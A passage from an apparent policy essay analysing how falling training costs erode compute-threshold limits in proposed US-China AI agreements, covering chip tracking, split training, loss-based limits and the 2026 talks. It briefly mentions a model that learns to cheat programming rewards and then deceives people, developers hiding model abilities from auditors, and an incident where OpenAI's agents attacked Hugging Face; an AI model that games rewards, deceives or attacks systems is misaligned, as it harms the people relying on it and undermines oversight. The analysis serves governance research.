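The August 2026 pauses are the clearest documented change in the other direction. OpenAI spent weeks securing its systems and added monitoring to all of its stronger models' reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move some safety work from the weeks before release into training, so the time between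 finishing a model and releasing it could get shorter even as total testing increased.

To find out whether competition shortens testing, researchers would need to know when developers began and finished testing each model, and how many hours and how much compute they used. They could then check whether developers test less when a rival is about to release a similar model. If testing time fell just as much when no rival was close to releasing one, better tools would be a more likely explanation than competition.

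## What efficiency gains do to agreements between states

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to slow AI development together, neither country's developers would lose ground by waiting, as long as each government could check that the other was complying. Most proposals would limit training compute, because inspectors can count chips. But as methods improve, developers can build increasingly capable models within a fixed compute limit.

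### Why proposals limit compute

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies are involved in making chips. According to *The Closing Window*, a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the chipmaking machines. Governments could register new chips at the factory. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

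Large clusters are also hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

Limits on training are easier to enforce than limits on use. Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wrote *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Governments therefore have a much better chance of keeping a dangerous model out of use if they act before anyone has trained it.

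Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work on computers that both countries trust. Another option is to restrict connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips might have fast links within each group but slow links to the outside. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for a large training run. Most of these methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology.

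### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose governments learn that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have a dangerous ability. They ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the margin is gone after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln r}$$

years. The table uses the rates from the earlier section on efficiency measurements.

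| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the rate describes | Time until the ability fits under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Better pretraining methods | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Best guess for all training | 1 year |
| 16× | Catch-up progress, median estimate | 10 months |
| 60× | Catch-up progress, highest estimate | 7 months |

The right rate of efficiency gain to assume depends on the purpose of the threshold. If governments want to stop anyone from developing an ability that no model has yet, they should use the frontier rate, because nobody can distill a model that doesn't exist. That rate is probably between threefold and tenfold a year, so the margin would last one to two years. If the ability already exists and governments want to stop other states or groups from copying it, they should use the faster catch-up rate, and ten months is a reasonable estimate of how long the margin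 would last. One unreliable data point inflates the 60-fold rate, but that rate is still useful for deciding how often to review a threshold, since reviewing too late does more harm than reviewing too early.

A threshold on training also misses gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that American, European, British and Chinese efforts to regulate frontier AI largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs. By then, developers were already turning to reasoning.

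### Lower thresholds and smaller clusters

According to Barnett, as efficiency gains continue, governments have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller clusters, because a cluster that was once too small to matter can eventually train a dangerous model.

As the compute threshold falls, the agreement covers more ordinary developers. At DeepSeek's reported costs, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $15 million, which few organisations would spend on a single model. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold set at that level has to fall to 10²³ FLOP within two years. A run of that size costs about $150,000, so the agreement would restrict many start-ups and some university departments.

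The second consequence is harder to deal with. An Nvidia H100 running at a third of its top speed performs about 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) a year, so 10,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in later years.

| Years from now | H100s needed if efficiency grows 3× a year | H100s needed if efficiency grows 10× a year |
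|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 4 | 120 | 1 |

Inspectors could plausibly watch every cluster of 10,000 chips in the world. Clusters of 100 would be harder to watch because there are far more of them, and a single chip can be hidden in a suitcase. Barnett concludes that limits on compute would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

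The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Some of the largest past gains came from methods that work best at large scale, so efficiency should improve more slowly for small training runs. A threshold would also slow the research that weakens it, because developers could no longer test ideas in frontier-sized models. Both effects would give governments more time, but nobody knows how much, and smaller yearly gains would still gradually weaken the threshold.

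Barnett also rates how hard it would be to reverse each development that weakens governments' control. The spread of chips is only "difficult" to reverse, because governments could in principle find and collect them. Algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse. These ratings are judgements, but the second seems right, because a training method can fit in a few pages and nobody can withdraw it once thousands of people have read it. Governments that wait therefore have to start from a lower threshold, which would be a hundred times lower after two years if algorithms improve tenfold each year.

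The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a state has no way yet to prove to another that every copy is gone. Barnett sees no clear warning sign before the point of no return, and so recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, even if they don't yet want to restrict anything.

### Restricting research

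If better methods erode the threshold, governments could also restrict research into them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, proposes this. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI systems. Barnett's paper builds on this proposal and estimates that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

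Even an imperfect restriction would help. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to twofold, the margin in the earlier example would last 3.3 years instead of one.

But research is much harder to inspect than chips. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of leading AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Researchers could respond by moving to a country that refused to take part. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres might also refuse them access to classified research, and its rivals would then suspect a secret programme whether or not it had one. Still, few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if several of them stopped publishing and dropped out of sight.

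Another objection is that the same research often has both dangerous and harmless uses. DeepSeek's compressed attention lets a chip serve more customers, but it also makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A treaty that banned it would make chatbots more expensive, but without a ban some training costs would keep falling. Better data, a major source of efficiency gains, causes a similar problem because companies clean and organise text for many reasons unrelated to frontier AI.

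Governments could limit the damage with a narrow ban on research that makes general-purpose models more capable. Barnett prefers this because it would allow AI that is not catastrophically dangerous, such as specialised tools. Officials would still have to judge many borderline cases, and developers would have an incentive to describe general research as specialised. Cheaper training also helps safety researchers, who could afford fewer experiments if efficiency stopped improving.

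AI systems that do research are the most serious problem for this remedy. The proposed regime would allow people to run existing models, and running a model is how an AI agent does research. If such agents could make discoveries without much human help, a small group with enough chips could do the work of a large research staff, and interviews with well-known scientists would reveal little. METR's estimate that AI has caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests this is no longer a distant concern.

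Governments could respond by monitoring what models do as well as how developers train them. Inspectors might check a data centre's workloads for AI research, or verify that its chips run only approved models. But because running a trained model takes so few chips, they would have to monitor small clusters too, and the agreement would lose much of the advantage of targeting training. A ban on research is therefore much easier to enforce if governments adopt it before AI can do most of the research.

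### Splitting a training run across many sites

Developers can also avoid scrutiny by spreading a training run over many small clusters. Usually, each cluster gets a copy of the model and a share of the data, trains separately, and regularly combines what its copy has learned with the others. Combining the copies used to require extremely fast connections, but Kryś and colleagues report that newer methods often cut communication by a factor of 500, so that ordinary internet connections may be enough.

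Start-ups have trained models with about ten billion parameters this way, using chips on different continents. The training run for one of them, INTELLECT-1, combined the separate copies of the model only once every 38 minutes. These models score lower on benchmarks than other models of similar size, and nobody has shown publicly that the method works for frontier models over such slow connections.

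A developer could use the method to split a banned run into pieces that each fall below a compute threshold, and rent the chips for each piece from a different cloud company. The companies might spot the pattern in the data passing between the sites, but only if they shared information about their customers. The developer could also make the pattern harder to see by combining the copies less often.

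However, splitting a run doesn't reduce the total number of operations. In the earlier example, a developer that wanted to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in clusters of 100 chips would need 100 clusters for a year, and counting chips at the factory would still reveal that 10,000 were missing. Kryś and colleagues conclude that compute and export controls will stay relevant for the foreseeable future, and that large companies will benefit most from the new methods because they can adopt them quickly.

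The greater danger comes from combining split training with efficiency gains. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the developer needs only ten hidden clusters after one year and one after two years. Governments could require monitoring of every cluster with more than a certain amount of memory, as Barnett suggests, but they would have to revise that limit too.

### Limiting ability instead of compute

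A limit on what a model can do does not have this weakness. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

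OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had suggested the measure a week before. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss described earlier, so a model that always has to choose between two equally likely tokens has a perplexity of two.

The Chinchilla curve shows why such a limit still works after efficiency gains. With today's methods, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of 1.80. Once methods are ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the same loss, and a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a better model, with a loss of 1.77. A limit set at a loss of 1.80 would stop both runs at the same level of performance without revision.

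Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to explain much of the acceleration in AI research.

OpenAI's proposal is still only an outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Governments could turn this proposal for companies into a treaty, but they would need to answer all three questions.

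### What a limit on loss misses

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which matters much more when loss is the basis for a limit than when it is used for research.

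Some of Kaplan's figures, reproduced by the Chinese site Sina Finance (2026), show how badly a limit based on loss could go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a higher loss, about 0.90, but scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Open-weight models still improved about half as fast at a fixed loss. Ivanov concludes that, if closed models behave the same way, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could easily be smaller, because developers would put more effort into the kinds of training the limit doesn't cover.

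According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to ensure that a model does what people want. For example, a model that learns to earn rewards by cheating on programming tasks may go on to deceive people in other situations. A limit on loss could therefore slow the growth of models' abilities but make some models less safe.

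Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives a probability of zero to text that people write, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. To catch these, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

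Larsen and colleagues also worry about methods that developers discover but can't yet use. Suppose a limit holds for two years while methods become ten times as efficient each year. A state that then left the agreement could train a model with 100 times the effective compute on the same chips. It would gain 15 months of progress, at the earlier growth rate of 40-fold a year, in the time one training run takes. Thieves could also pass the unused methods to a state that had never signed. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because a delay is valuable even if some of the progress comes later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on better methods.

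An ability limit solves the problem of falling thresholds, but states would still need to restrict research and count chips. To check a rival's model, inspectors need to know that they are testing the real one, and the rival needs to know that the inspectors can't copy it. Secure hardware may eventually provide both assurances, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped government. More importantly, tests can cover only the models that a state admits to having. The best way to find a secret model is to look for the chips that trained it, and efficiency gains make that harder.

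The most promising agreement would probably combine the two kinds of limit. A low compute threshold would decide which training runs inspectors examine, and tests after all training would decide which models a developer may use or improve. Governments would still have to lower the compute threshold, but a delay in doing so would do less harm, because a model above the threshold would also have to pass the tests. Small secret runs would remain a problem.

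### Who has to sign

As the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, more states can reach it, and an agreement has to cover all of them. The more states there are, the less likely it is that all of them sign, even if each is fairly willing. If each has an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all sign is 81% with two states and 35% with ten. Each new member also adds data centres to inspect.

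The United States and China could reduce the problem by negotiating with each other and then persuading their allies to join. Barnett thinks this is plausible today because the two countries dominate both AI and world politics, but expects it to become harder if AI development spreads or fewer states side clearly with either power. Export controls also reduce the number of governments that matter to an agreement by keeping chips in fewer places, but they are a major source of conflict between the two governments that matter most.

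The United States might not need an agreement if its lead were secure enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest that with strict chip controls and very good protection against theft, it could manage frontier AI through domestic rules, at least for a while. Efficiency gains shorten that period because other states need fewer chips each year to reach the same ability.

A short lead could make the leading country more willing to sign an agreement limiting AI. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and both countries agree not to go beyond the best current American model. If China keeps its pace, it reaches the limit seven months later and the American lead is gone. With a two-year lead, the United States would give up two years of advantage under the same agreement. A short lead would also give China more reason to sign, because the limit would not leave it far behind for long.

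But a short lead also makes cheating more tempting. When two countries are nearly equal, either could take the lead with a few months of secret training. Inspectors would have to discover the violation within that time, and efficiency gains would make this harder by shrinking the cluster needed. Near-parity may therefore help the two governments reach an agreement and then make it harder for them to trust it.

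### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

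Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

These statements fit the idea that a short lead makes both sides more willing to negotiate, since China was only six to nine months behind at the time. They are weak evidence for it, because neither side cited the size of the lead as a reason. A series of alarming incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, could have brought the two governments together instead. Only two states took part in the talks, so they also can't show whether more states would make an agreement harder.

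The measures the governments described are also very different from a limit on training. Efficiency gains would not directly weaken a channel for incidents or a rule that people must take part in military decisions, because both work the same way whether a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train or 10²³. But the gains could increase the number of states that such arrangements need to include. A compute threshold would require each country to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. This is not unthinkable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but "joint guardrails" could mean something much more modest.
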